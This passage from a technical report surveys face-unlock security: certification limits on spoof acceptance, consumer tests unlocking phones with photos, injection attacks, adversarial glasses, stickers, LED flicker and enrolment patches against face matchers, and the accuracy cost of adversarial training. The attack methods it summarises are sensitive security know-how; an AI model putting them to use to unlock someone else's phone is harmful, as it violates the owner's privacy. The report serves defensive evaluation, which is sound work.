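| 1 | 20–30% | up to 30% | up to 40% | up to 40% | 1 in 50,000 | 10% |

All three classes have the same limits on FAR and FRR. A Class 1 phone may therefore be as good as a Class 3 phone at rejecting random strangers but much worse at rejecting a photo of its owner. The FRR limit also prevents a manufacturer from qualifying for Class 3 with a liveness check so strict that it rejects the owner one time in five.

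A measured SAR can be some way off the true rate. Android recommends aiming for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which leaves a measured 7% anywhere between 2% and 12%. A phone that only just qualifies for Class 3 could thus belong in the middle of Class 2. For a 5-point margin, Android lists 385 attempts per face, or about 32 hours of work for ten faces at 30 seconds an attempt. That figure assumes a SAR of 50%, where chance variation is greatest. At a SAR of 7%, the minimum of 100 attempts would give the same margin:

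1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 / 100) = 0.05

This holds only if the attempts are independent, and repeated attempts on one face are not. Seven unlocks in 100 could come from seven different people, or all from one person whose face the liveness check handles badly. In the second case, nine owners are fairly safe, but the tenth owner's phone opens for a photo 70% of the time. Finding out how common such people are requires testing more faces, rather than making more attempts on the same ten. Android advises manufacturers to prepare their attacks on people of different sexes, ages and ethnic groups.

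SAR also depends on the skill of the testers. The security company IOActive (2025) first studies how a phone's face recognition works, then designs attacks for it, and calculates SAR once an attack succeeds. A less inventive laboratory could give the same phone a better score.

### Three tries with a photo

Phones in Classes 1 and 2 must ask for the PIN, pattern or password after three failed attempts or four hours without use. If each try with a spoof succeeds independently, an attacker's chance of getting in within three tries is

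1 − (1 − SAR)³

At a SAR of 7%, the top of the Class 3 band, an attacker with three tries has about a 20% chance (1 − 0.93³) that at least one spoof succeeds. The chance rises to 49% at a SAR of 20% and 66% at 30%. Android's class table does not list the three-try limit for Class 3, and with five tries at 7% the chance would be 30%.

At a FAR of 1 in 50,000, a random stranger with three tries gets in at most once in about 16,700 cases. An attacker with a spoof is more than 3,000 times as likely to get in, even at a SAR of 7%. But SAR counts only attackers who have already made a good copy of the owner's face, and most people who find a phone on a bus do not know whose it is. If fewer than about 1 in 3,300 of the people who try to open a phone brought a spoof, chance matches would be the larger risk at these rates. SAR is more relevant for an owner whose partner or colleague wants to read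 their messages, because that person probably has plenty of photos of the owner.

Repeated spoof attempts also may not be independent. If a spoof always works on one owner in five and never on the others, three tries give the attacker the same 20% chance as one. Real phones probably fall between this case and full independence.

The test still leaves out LED light and crafted patterns, though Android plans to add them if researchers show that they work against depth-based systems.

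### FIDO and NIST pass marks

FIDO and NIST call SAR the impostor attack presentation accept rate. FIDO's current rules, version 4.1, date from January 2025. The fourth revision of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* appeared in July 2025. The guidelines apply to US government services, and other organisations use them as a model.

| Scheme | Limit on spoofs accepted | How the limit applies | Limit on FRR |
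|---|---|---|---|
| Android Class 3 | 7% | Overall rate; any one type may reach 40% | 10% |
| FIDO BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% | Each of 14 types separately | 7% (Level 1) or 5% (1+) |
| FIDO BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% | Each of 14 types separately | 7% (Level 2) or 5% (2+) |
| NIST SP 800-63B-4 | below 7% | Recommended, not required | below 5%, recommended |

The 7% figure appears in three of the four rows, but it is hardest to meet under FIDO. Suppose a laboratory tries 14 types of spoof equally often, and 13 never work while an elaborate mask works 40% of the time. The overall SAR is 2.9%, which Android would allow in Class 3, although it strongly recommends no more than 7% for any one type. The FIDO Alliance would refuse certification at every level because of the mask.

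Android and FIDO also count attempts differently. When a phone captures too little of the spoof to attempt a match, Android excludes the try from the total, while FIDO includes it but doesn't count it as an error. If an attacker shows a photo 100 times, and the phone captures too little 50 times and unlocks 5 times, SAR is 10% under Android's rule and 5% under FIDO's. But FIDO scores a whole transaction, which may include several attempts, giving a spoof more chances to succeed.

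FIDO's limits on FAR are harder to compare. Its laboratories test for either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, depending on the level, but the summary table and the text of the rules give different limits for Levels 1+ and 2.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require face recognition to include a liveness check and to have a FAR of 1 in 10,000 or better in every demographic group. A face may serve only as one of two factors, alongside a physical device such as the phone. Requiring the device blocks an attacker in another country, but not a thief who has the phone. The limit on retries is generous. A biometric system may allow five failures in a row before it imposes a delay of at least 30 seconds between tries, or ten if it has a liveness check that meets NIST's requirements. A spoof that works 7% of the time has a 30% chance of success within five tries and a 52% chance within ten, so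 an operator worried about thieves has good reason to set a lower limit, as the guidelines allow.

Some vendors report results far better than the pass marks. trinamiX, which makes face authentication hardware that sits behind a phone's display, claims a SAR of 0% in both Android's and FIDO's tests (trinamiX's *Certified to meet the highest biometric security demands*). A score of zero still has a margin of error. If none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

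### Consumer tests of phones on sale

Consumer groups run a much simpler test on the phones people buy. They hold a photo of the owner up to the camera. In the newest results, the Dutch Consumers' Association unlocked 92 of 133 phones this way, according to TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026). Speight reports that Which? unlocked a similar share. Which?'s *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo* (2023) reports an earlier test, and Biometric Update's *More than a third of smartphone facial biometric systems defeated with photo* describes a Dutch test from 2019.

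| Test | Phones tested | Phones fooled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Consumers' Association, July 2026 (tested since June 2023 and still on sale) | 133 | 92 | 69% |
| Which?, spring 2026 (tested since October 2022) | 208 | 133 | 64% |
| Which?, 2023 (tested since August 2022) | 48 | 19 | 40% |
| Dutch Consumers' Association, 2019 | 110 | 42 | 38% |

The share has risen, but each group chooses which models to test, and the mix of cheap and expensive phones may have changed. Which? found that 53% of phones failed in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025, so its figures don't show a steady rise. These percentages are the share of tested models that a photo could unlock, whereas SARs measure the rate of success per attempt. A phone that passes has resisted a printed photo but has not been tested against videos or masks.

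Paying more does not guarantee a better liveness check. The Dutch failures include the Samsung S25 Ultra at €1,250 and an Oppo at €1,300. Samsung's newer Galaxy S26 phones passed Which?'s tests, as did recent Pixels and phones with depth cameras, including iPhones with Face ID and some of Honor's "Pro" models. The Dutch group found face unlock safe on every Apple and Google phone it tested. In November 2026, after those tests, a blogger reportedly used a photo to unlock an iPhone Duo, which uses an ordinary front camera for face unlock (快科技's *博主实测翻车* (2026)).

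A phone that can be unlocked with a photo does not necessarily break Android's rules. Fairphone told Which? that its face unlock belongs to Class 1, where a SAR of up to 30% is acceptable. Honor said that systems without depth sensing have technical limits and that photos, videos or silicone masks can trick them. These manufacturers treat face unlock as a convenience, and buyers may not know that Android has a stricter class.

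### The path from the camera to the matcher

All of these tests put the spoof in front of the camera. An attacker who controls the phone's software could instead replace the pictures after the camera has taken them, which is called an injection attack. A liveness check that catches every print and mask may miss this attack, because a genuine video of the owner fed straight into the system has no paper grain, screen pixels or visible edges.

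The defence is a trusted path, which stops other software from changing the pictures on their way to the matcher. Android counts a system as secure if even an attacker who controls the operating system's kernel cannot read the raw face data or insert false data that affects the decision. Android requires this for Classes 2 and 3 but allows an insecure path for Class 1. Face ID's signed captures serve the same purpose as the trusted path.

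A trusted path guarantees only that the pictures came from the camera. If the camera was pointed at a photo, the matcher receives an authentic picture of a photo. Apple protects the iPhone Duo's camera data from the operating system, but Olma points out that how well a phone isolates face data is a separate question from how reliably it recognises its owner.

Checking faces over the internet is harder because the pictures come from phones the operator does not control. Criminals can use tools that make a fake photo or video look like a live camera feed, such as the Android toolkit described in *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems pretending they're live* (Okunytė, 2026). NIST recommends comparing faces on the user's own device where possible, because an attack on a central service can affect many more people. An operator that compares faces centrally must authenticate the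 camera or the device containing it before the capture and receive the pictures over a protected channel.

Random challenges also help here, because the attacker has to generate a convincing response on the spot. FIDO certification gives an operator little evidence of how well such defences work. For remote identity checks, the FIDO Alliance requires the vendor to document its protection against injection, and the laboratory verifies the documentation but doesn't have to attempt an attack. An operator that wants stronger assurance can commission its own attack tests or accept only cameras it can authenticate, which would turn away some customers with older phones or ordinary webcams.

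## Adversarial attacks on face authentication

An adversarial example is the attacker's own face, or a picture of it, altered until the matcher accepts it as the owner's. Neither FAR nor SAR measures how well a system resists such attacks.

### The search for an altered picture

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication*, define a successful attack by two conditions. In the notation used earlier, they are

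x′ = x + r, where no entry of r is larger than ε in either direction

‖f(x′) − f(xᵉ)‖² < δ

Here x is a picture of the attacker, r is the change to it, and xᵉ is the picture the victim enrolled. Wang and colleagues set ε to 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, so the change is hard to see.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 numbers. Suppose, for simplicity, that a matcher computes a similarity score by multiplying each number by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001 and adding up the results. Raising every number with a positive weight and lowering every number with a negative weight, each by 8/255 of the full scale, increases the score by 37,632 × 8/255 × 0.001, or 1.18. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.006. Real matchers are more complicated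 than a sum, but they respond to very small changes in roughly the same way. Anyone who has the matcher's weights can compute which way to shift every number at once, shift them all slightly, and repeat.

The attacker rarely has xᵉ or the encrypted template, so they aim at some other photo of the owner, xʳ, and hope that it lies close enough to the template. The ordinary distances (the square roots of the squared ones) obey

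distance from x′ to xᵉ ≤ distance from x′ to xʳ + distance from xʳ to xᵉ

If δ is 1.1, the matcher accepts ordinary distances up to 1.05. In the invented example used for the match threshold, two pictures of one person were on average a squared distance of 0.6 apart, or 0.77 in ordinary distance. At that separation, the attacker is certain to succeed only within 0.27 of the photo, or within 0.17 if δ is 0.9. Attackers may succeed from further away, since the two gaps need not point in the same direction, but a tighter threshold leaves them less room.

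### Attackers' goals and knowledge

Some attacks aim only to stop the system from recognising someone, which researchers call evasion, dodging or obfuscation. Evasion is usually easier than impersonation because any wrong answer counts as a success. It interests people who want to avoid surveillance or keep their online photos out of face search engines, but it doesn't help a thief, because the phone already rejects the thief's face. Many studies measure only evasion, so their success rates are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could unlock a phone.

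Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows none of this and often builds the attack on a different model, hoping it will also work on the target. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, point out that white-box access may be unrealistic because developers usually keep their models' parameters private. Wang and colleagues rank the enrolled data as hardest to steal, followed by any defence module, the matcher, and a photo of the victim. They call an attack "gray-box" if the attacker has the matcher but not the enrolled picture.

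A third distinction is between changing a digital file and changing what the camera sees. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) showed in *Accessorize to a Crime* that the second is much harder. When they could alter any pixel of the face in a file, every attempt at impersonation succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 brightness levels per pixel. But printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, which would obscure changes that small. Physical attacks therefore drop the limit ε on the change to each pixel and make strong, visible changes to a small area, such as a pair of glasses.

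Using an altered file against a phone would take an injection attack, which a trusted path is meant to prevent.

### Why attacks carry over between matchers

Matchers from different developers learn the same task, often from overlapping collections of celebrity photos, so they tend to respond to similar features. A change that brings a face closer to the victim's in one matcher is therefore likely to do so in another, though by less.

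The toy score shows why an attack built on one matcher can also work on another that only partly agrees with it. Suppose that changing a number in the picture moves both matchers' scores the same way for 60% of the numbers and opposite ways for the other 40%. An attack built on the first matcher then raises the second's score by 0.24, which is a fifth of the 1.18 rise in the first's score but still about 40 times the effect of random noise.

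Attackers can improve their odds by designing one attack against several matchers at once, which favours changes that affect all of them. In *UniID*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, Wu, Cheng and colleagues used 11 matchers to design digital patches and tested them on matchers they had left out. Attacks that have to achieve more seem to transfer less well to new matchers. Patches meant to let one accomplice pass as somebody else worked 96% of the time on three open matchers, about 4 percentage points less than when the attacker knew the matcher. Patches meant for three accomplices at once worked 34% of the time, about 40 points less than when the attacker knew the matcher.

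Transfer also has limits that a defender can use. *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (2020) reports that comparing faces with several networks makes impersonation by invisible changes almost infeasible.

### Physical experiments

Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with patterned eyeglass frames they had printed. Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, put a printed sticker on a hat. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation*, altered the room's lighting, and Wu and colleagues had a person wear a printed patch while enrolling. None of the four papers describes a liveness check in its physical tests, and all four attacked systems that used flat images without depth data.

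| Study | System tested | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues, glasses | Two networks whose weights the attackers knew | 3 | Impersonation in 16% to 100% of pictures, depending on the pairing |
| Komkov and Petiushko, hat sticker | Open ArcFace model, weights known | 10 | Evasion only; a large fall in similarity, with no success rate given |
| Fang and colleagues, LED light | Dlib, FaceNet and ArcFace, all open | 3 | Two different people matched in 69% to 100% of tests |
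| Wu and colleagues, patch at enrolment | Face++ and ArcSoft, both commercial | 20 | One accomplice accepted in 87% and 86% of attacks |

**Glasses.** The three people in the first study were its authors, photographed at a fixed distance in a room without exterior windows. The networks picked the most likely person from a list of 10 or 143 instead of using the distance rule, so an impersonator only had to resemble the target more than anyone else on the list. When Sharif and colleagues also required a minimum level of confidence, as a phone in effect does, impersonation always failed for two of the six pairs of impersonator and target, and succeeded in 48% to 100% of pictures for the other four.

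These results do not carry over well to newer matchers. In *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020), such glasses fooled the matchers in digital files but failed in front of a camera. According to the study, they failed because the frames cover a small area and the matchers were trained on much more data. The study's own attack, which used stickers on the face, was on average half as successful on camera as in digital files, and people who faced the camera directly could hardly fool ArcFace.

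**The hat sticker.** Komkov and Petiushko call ArcFace a "Face ID system", but they did not test Apple's Face ID. They measured cosine similarity, which for embeddings of length 1 is related to the squared distance by

squared distance = 2 × (1 − similarity)

The sticker lowered most people's similarity to their own reference photo by more than 0.5, which adds more than 1 to the squared distance. In nine of the ten cases, similarity ended at or below 0.2, a squared distance of at least 1.6. The two weakest effects were on children under 10, whose similarity was lower to begin with. The sticker also worked on other open matchers, though less strongly. On a phone, it would only lock out an owner who wore it.

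An LED lamp can flicker too fast for people to notice, but many cameras record a picture row by row, so the flicker shows up as dark stripes across the face. Fang and colleagues used wide stripes to stop face detectors from finding a face in at least 92% of pictures, which on a phone would send the owner to the passcode. Narrow stripes made face matchers treat two different people as the same person. Fang and colleagues call this attack "dodging", although its effect is a false match.

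Both of the compared pictures contained the stripes. To open a phone this way, an attacker would have needed to control the lighting both when the owner enrolled and during the attack. The experiment used a Huawei Mate 20 only as a camera; the pictures went to the open matchers, not to the phone's own face unlock.

Wu and colleagues' attack uses a disguise at enrolment rather than at the unlock attempt. An insider, such as an employee, enrols while wearing a patch that shifts the template to a point between their own face and an accomplice's. Both people can then pass authentication without a disguise.

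An example with three-entry embeddings shows how this works. If the insider is at (1, 0, 0) and the accomplice is at (0, 1, 0), the squared distance between them is 2, and a system with any sensible threshold would not match them. A template halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71, 0), is at a squared distance of 0.59 from each, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 accepts both. With a second accomplice at (0, 0, 1), the central point is at a squared distance of 0.85 from all three people, so the same system rejects them all. In the experiment, the success rate also fell as the group grew, to 41% on Face++ and 47% on ArcSoft with two accomplices, and to 2% or less with three or more.

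In digital tests on one open matcher, the strictest match threshold that Wu and colleagues tried refused nearly 40% of genuine users and still let an accomplice through. Supervising enrolment is much less burdensome, yet 85% of the 52 face authentication users they surveyed said that nobody had supervised theirs. The attack matters mostly to operators, because the owner of a personal phone who wants to let a friend in can enrol the friend as a second appearance.

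Other researchers have projected light patterns onto the attacker's face. In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), 25 people tried to pass as the actor Rowan Atkinson, with successful impersonations on two open matchers and one commercial system.

### What weakens an attack in practice

An attacker who knows the matcher may still not know how the system prepares the picture. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, using 3,000 photos of 300 celebrities. They built three evasion attacks against ArcFace and changed only the face detector, the program that decides where to crop. When the attack and the system used the same detector, 99% to 100% of attacks worked. With a different detector, the success rate fell to as low as 22%. The method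 of resizing the cropped picture made hardly any difference.

The alterations slightly shifted the area that the detector picked out as the face, which weakened two of the three attacks even against the detector they had been built for. But keeping the cropping method secret is not a dependable defence. When Croft and colleagues built an attack to withstand several crops at once, its success rate against one unfamiliar detector rose from 66% to 90%.

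Lighting also affects whether these attacks work. The enrolment patch worked more than 80% of the time at 200 to 400 lux, which covers most indoor rooms, but only about 10% of the time at 600 lux. Fang and colleagues found that their stripes still worked with some daylight and additional lamps.

A limit on tries mainly stops attackers from using the phone itself to improve the attack. Fang and colleagues' search relied on the matcher reporting the distance between two faces, and they note that an earlier black-box method needed thousands of queries. A phone reports only success or failure, and allows only a few tries. The limit does less against someone who has prepared the attack elsewhere. If a disguise works on 16% of tries, and the tries are independent, an attacker has a 58% chance of getting in within the five tries an iPhone allows.

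The liveness check may not help much, because the attacker is a living person whose eyes move and whose face has depth. The check could still detect a patch of printed paper if the manufacturer had trained it to.

Depth sensing should be a bigger obstacle because printed colours and stripes of light do not change the shape of the attacker's face, which a matcher can compare along with its appearance. A pattern designed for a colour camera may also look different in infrared. These points do not prove that a depth camera is safe. Wu and colleagues suggested projecting infrared patterns to attack systems that use infrared light, but they had not tried it.

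### How the evaluator's choices change the result

Published attack success rates depend on the picture researchers give the matcher and the threshold they apply. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examines 13 methods for altering photos so that face recognition misreads them. These methods are meant to protect people's privacy online, but they use the same technique as an attack.

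Almost none of the 13 methods were tested on faces aligned and cropped as they would be in a deployed system. Most tests shrank the whole photo, or a rough box around the face, to the matcher's input size. Ten of the methods were also tested with the same four thresholds, one for each of four matchers. These thresholds date from 2021 or earlier, and no paper explains them.

The thresholds were supposed to give a FAR of 1%. The measured FAR was 0.8% to 2.0% on properly cropped faces and 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photos. Whole photos share backgrounds and framing, so the matcher gives pictures of different people higher similarity scores, and the threshold has to be stricter. The first two rows of the table show how proper cropping affects evasion, and the last two show how a corrected threshold affects impersonation.

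| Method | What changed | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack (MI-FGSM), evasion | Cropping | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Attack concentrated on the face, evasion | Cropping | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| AMT-GAN, impersonation | Threshold | 30.2% | 14.1% |
| DiffAM, impersonation | Threshold | 31.6% | 14.7% |

If a study's matching threshold is too loose, its results will overstate how easy impersonation is and understate how easy evasion is. A loose threshold accepts more faces as matches, which helps an attacker who is trying to match someone else and hinders one who is trying not to be recognized.

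The standard attack was fragile. Shifting the software's sampling points in the photo by half a pixel of the shrunken picture cut the attack's success by up to 55.5 percentage points. Some of its apparent transfer between matchers arose because both received pictures shrunk in exactly the same way. But when Parlayıcı and colleagues built the attack to account for realistic cropping, its success on cropped faces rose from 24.4% to 74.6%.

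Even the corrected figures assume a FAR of 1%. Android requires 1 in 50,000, which is 500 times stricter, and Apple's figure for Face ID is 1 in 1,000,000, which is 10,000 times stricter. The same altered pictures would impersonate people less often at those settings, but the published rates aren't enough to calculate how much less often.

### Whether some faces are easier targets

In *One of a Kind*, Garofalo, Van hamme and colleagues asked whether a distinctive face is harder to attack. They scored each person's uniqueness by comparing how far the person's pictures lie from other people's with how far they lie from one another. They then searched for the smallest ε at which an altered picture no longer matched the same person's original.

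People with more distinctive faces needed larger changes on all six networks. Kendall's tau, which measures the strength of this link, ranged from 0.34 to 0.49. A tau of 0.4 means that, of two people picked at random, the more distinctive one is also harder to attack about 70% of the time.

Nearly all of the effect came from how consistent a person's own pictures were, and distance from other people added little. This makes sense for evasion, since someone whose pictures vary widely needs only a small change to cross the threshold. But Garofalo and colleagues tested only evasion, in digital files and with full knowledge of the networks. They left impersonation for later work, so a manufacturer could not assume that the same people are easy to impersonate. If it loosened the threshold for owners whose faces vary a lot, so that it rejected them less often, it would make evasion harder and impersonation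 easier.

Resemblance between attacker and victim seems to matter more for impersonation. In *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022), attackers succeeded only against victims with similar attributes. Wu and colleagues found the same when choosing accomplices. With two accomplices picked at random, their digital patch worked 22% of the time on one matcher. It worked every time after they chose people with similar embeddings and moved the patch to a better position. A sibling or similar-looking colleague already has the best odds of a chance match, and probably also needs the smallest adversarial change to impersonate the victim.

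### Attacks on real phones

None of the four physical experiments in the table above unlocked a phone. Sharif, Komkov, Fang and their colleagues attacked networks running on researchers' computers. Wu and colleagues came closest to attacking a deployed product. They tested systems from Face++ and ArcSoft, which sell face comparison to other companies, but they did so in a laboratory. Their results are more relevant to an operator that buys such a service and uses ordinary cameras than to Face ID or a recent Pixel.

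These studies document no case of a criminal using an adversarial example to unlock a phone. Such cases could still exist, because the studies are laboratory experiments rather than surveys of crime, and a victim might never learn how a thief unlocked the phone.

Criminals also have little reason to use adversarial examples while a photo of the owner opens so many phones and requires no knowledge of the matcher. Adversarial examples are worth the effort only against phones that stop photos, videos and masks, which are mostly the phones researchers have published the least about.

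## Training a face matcher to resist attack, and what it costs in accuracy

Adversarial training includes altered pictures in a matcher's training so that it learns to give the right answer on them. Researchers judge the result by clean accuracy, the share of right answers on ordinary pictures, and robust accuracy, the share of right answers when a stated attack may alter each picture within a stated limit. Adversarial training usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, so a phone would reject its owner more often, accept strangers more often, or both.

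### A minimum over a maximum

Yang and colleagues, who trained six hardened matchers for RobFR, write adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum. In slightly simplified notation, it is

minimise over w: the average over i of [ maximum over η of L(f(xᵢ + η), yᵢ) ], where no entry of η is larger than ε

Here xᵢ is a training picture, yᵢ is the person it shows, w stands for the network's weights, and η is the attacker's change to the picture. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's confidence in the right person falls. During training, a last layer classifies each picture as one of the people in the training set. The finished matcher uses only the embeddings, so the trainers can discard that layer.

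The maximum is the attacker's move and the minimum is the trainer's reply. Yang and colleagues set ε to 8 brightness levels out of 255 and alternated the two as follows:

1. For every number in the picture, compute whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and shift it by one level in that direction.
2. Pull back any number that has moved more than 8 levels from its original value.
3. Repeat the first two steps until there have been nine rounds.
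4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture, then go on to new pictures and attack the new weights.

In an invented example, the trainer can choose between two sets of weights, and the attacker can leave a picture alone or change it in one of two ways.

| Weights | Loss on the ordinary picture | Loss after change 1 | Loss after change 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
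| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training minimizes only the loss in the first column, so it selects A. Adversarial training selects B because it minimizes the loss in the last column, even though B does worse on the unaltered picture.

Each of the nine rounds of attack takes about as much computing as one ordinary training step, so training takes roughly ten times as long. The manufacturer does this extra computing only once. The hardened matcher has the same number of weights as an ordinary one of the same design, so it doesn't slow down the unlock.

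### TRADES and the weight between the two goals

Plain adversarial training never asks how the network does on the original picture. TRADES, a method from Zhang and colleagues' *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), scores the two goals separately and adds them:

L(f(x), y) + β × [ maximum over η of the difference between the outputs for x and x + η ]

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how far the attacker can shift the network's output, whether or not that output was correct. The trainer sets β (beta), the weight on the second term.

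Suppose the worst change shifts the output of A by 1.5 and that of B by 0.2. With β at 0.1, A scores 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25 and B scores 0.4 + 0.02 = 0.42, so training selects A. With β at 1, the scores are 1.6 and 0.6, so training selects B. The switch happens at a β of about 0.23. A manufacturer could train several matchers with different values of β and measure the refusals and resistance of each.

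Zhang and colleagues derive the method from a simple identity:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of pictures that the network gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary between two answers for the attacker to push them across. TRADES is designed to reduce that share without raising clean error too much.

### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

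Tsipras and colleagues argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that in some problems no training method can make a model resist attack without lowering its accuracy. Their example has two classes, +1 and −1, with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is very slightly correlated with the class.

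Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct class and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses only one of them is right about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 also has a mean of 0.03, but its standard deviation is only 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and a classifier that uses the average is right 99.87% of the time.

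Now let an attacker shift every feature by up to 0.06. The mean of the weak features moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and the same classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature, at +1 or −1, keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. The weak features therefore help accuracy and hurt robustness. A cleverer combination cannot escape the problem, because Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this example

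robust accuracy ≤ clean error × 0.95 / 0.05

With a clean error of 0.13%, robust accuracy can be at most about 2.6%.

A matcher may face a similar choice between a few broad features of a face and thousands of faint details of texture. But the proof applies only if the attacker can make one class look like the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yao-Yuan Yang et al., 2020) questioned whether real pictures meet that condition. It found that in standard image collections, every picture in one class is more than 2ε away from every picture in the other. With this separation, a rule that assigns each new picture to the nearer class is both accurate and robust, since a change of ε can't move a picture past the halfway point.

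Two photographs of different people, even twins, almost certainly differ at some pixel by more than 16 brightness levels, twice the usual limit on how much an attacker can change each pixel. This shows that an accurate and robust rule exists, but it may not be possible to learn that rule from a limited number of training pictures. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues attribute the observed loss of accuracy to the training methods then available.

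In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang and colleagues (2022) object to the usual definition of robustness, which requires a model to give the same answer everywhere within ε of a picture. If a permitted change really makes a blurry face look more like the owner's brother, a matcher must ignore that evidence to count as robust. They would instead compare the model's answer on the altered picture with the true probabilities for that picture, so a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly robust.

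These replies make it hard to argue that robustness must always reduce accuracy. But they are less useful than the measured loss of accuracy to a manufacturer that has to train a matcher with today's methods.

### The measured cost in object classifiers

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured that loss for 186 hardened models from RobustBench, a public ranking. The models sort pictures into categories such as cats and trucks, with 10 categories in the CIFAR-10 dataset, 100 in CIFAR-100, and 1,000 in ImageNet. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The fifth column compares each hardened model with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related design, and the last column includes only pairs with the same design.

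| Pictures and attack limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost | Lost, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per number | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels per number | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
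| ImageNet, 4 levels per number | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

In the second row, the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Bunzel considers attacks within this limit a weaker threat than changes of up to 8 levels per number, and training against them reduces accuracy the least.

About half of the comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a score for the exact one. This substitution matters most for CIFAR-100, where using only exact matches lowers the estimate by 3.5 points. Even so, no hardened model beat its ordinary counterpart by more than 0.4 points.

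On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels per number, the most robust model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. By the identity above, it gets 6.4% of ordinary pictures wrong, and the attack flips another 18.3%. The best ordinary classifier gets only 0.5% wrong. Newer hardened models have narrowed this gap, but this one would still make a poor lock, because an attacker allowed changes of that size would beat it about one time in four.

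These percentages don't transfer directly to faces. An object classifier chooses from a fixed list, whereas a face matcher has to compare people it never saw in training. A phone also needs a very low FAR, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to errors at that setting. At the same attack limit, the accuracy loss was more than twice as large with 100 categories as with 10. Matchers have to tell apart far more people than that, so they may lose even more accuracy, but these experiments didn't test them.

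### Hardened face matchers

RobFR compares 15 ordinary matchers, 9 defended ones and 2 commercial services. Three of the defences process the picture before matching and leave the matcher unchanged, while the other six use adversarial training. The last column below gives the smallest change to the picture that made the matcher accept one person as another when the attacker knew its weights, taking the median across pairs of faces.

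| Matcher | Clean accuracy | Change needed to impersonate, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| 15 ordinary matchers | 98.2% to 99.7% | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 99.6% | 1.1 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.2 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.8 |
| Standard adversarial training | 91.3% | 10.2 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.3 |
| Adversarial training with four face-specific losses | 85.0% to 88.9% | 10.0 to 12.7 |

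Adversarial training increased the change needed to fool the matcher roughly tenfold. The gain was smaller when the attack limited the total change rather than the change to each number, because training had not used a limit on the total. Random resizing and padding barely reduces accuracy, but its apparent strength may not last, because an attacker can prepare for several sizes at once, much as Croft and colleagues prepared for several crops.

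The choice among ordinary matchers made less difference, and more accurate ones such as ArcFace were not much more robust. Larger networks tended to resist better than the lightweight ones that suit a phone's processor, but an attacker still needed less than 1.5 levels against any of them. Yang and colleagues concluded that neither commercial service was acceptably robust.

Even 10 levels is a small change. Resisting changes of that size helps when an attacker feeds an altered file into the system, but the physical attacks described earlier make much larger changes to a small area. A matcher trained to resist faint changes across the whole image has not been trained against printed glasses or a sticker. RobFR's six hardened matchers therefore provide little evidence about attacks by somebody standing in front of a phone.

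The loss of accuracy is also worse than it looks, because RobFR measures accuracy at a threshold that no phone could use. It uses the threshold that gives the most correct answers on equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs. If the two kinds of error are equally common there, 91.3% accuracy means that the matcher refuses 8.7% of genuine attempts and admits about 1 stranger in 11.

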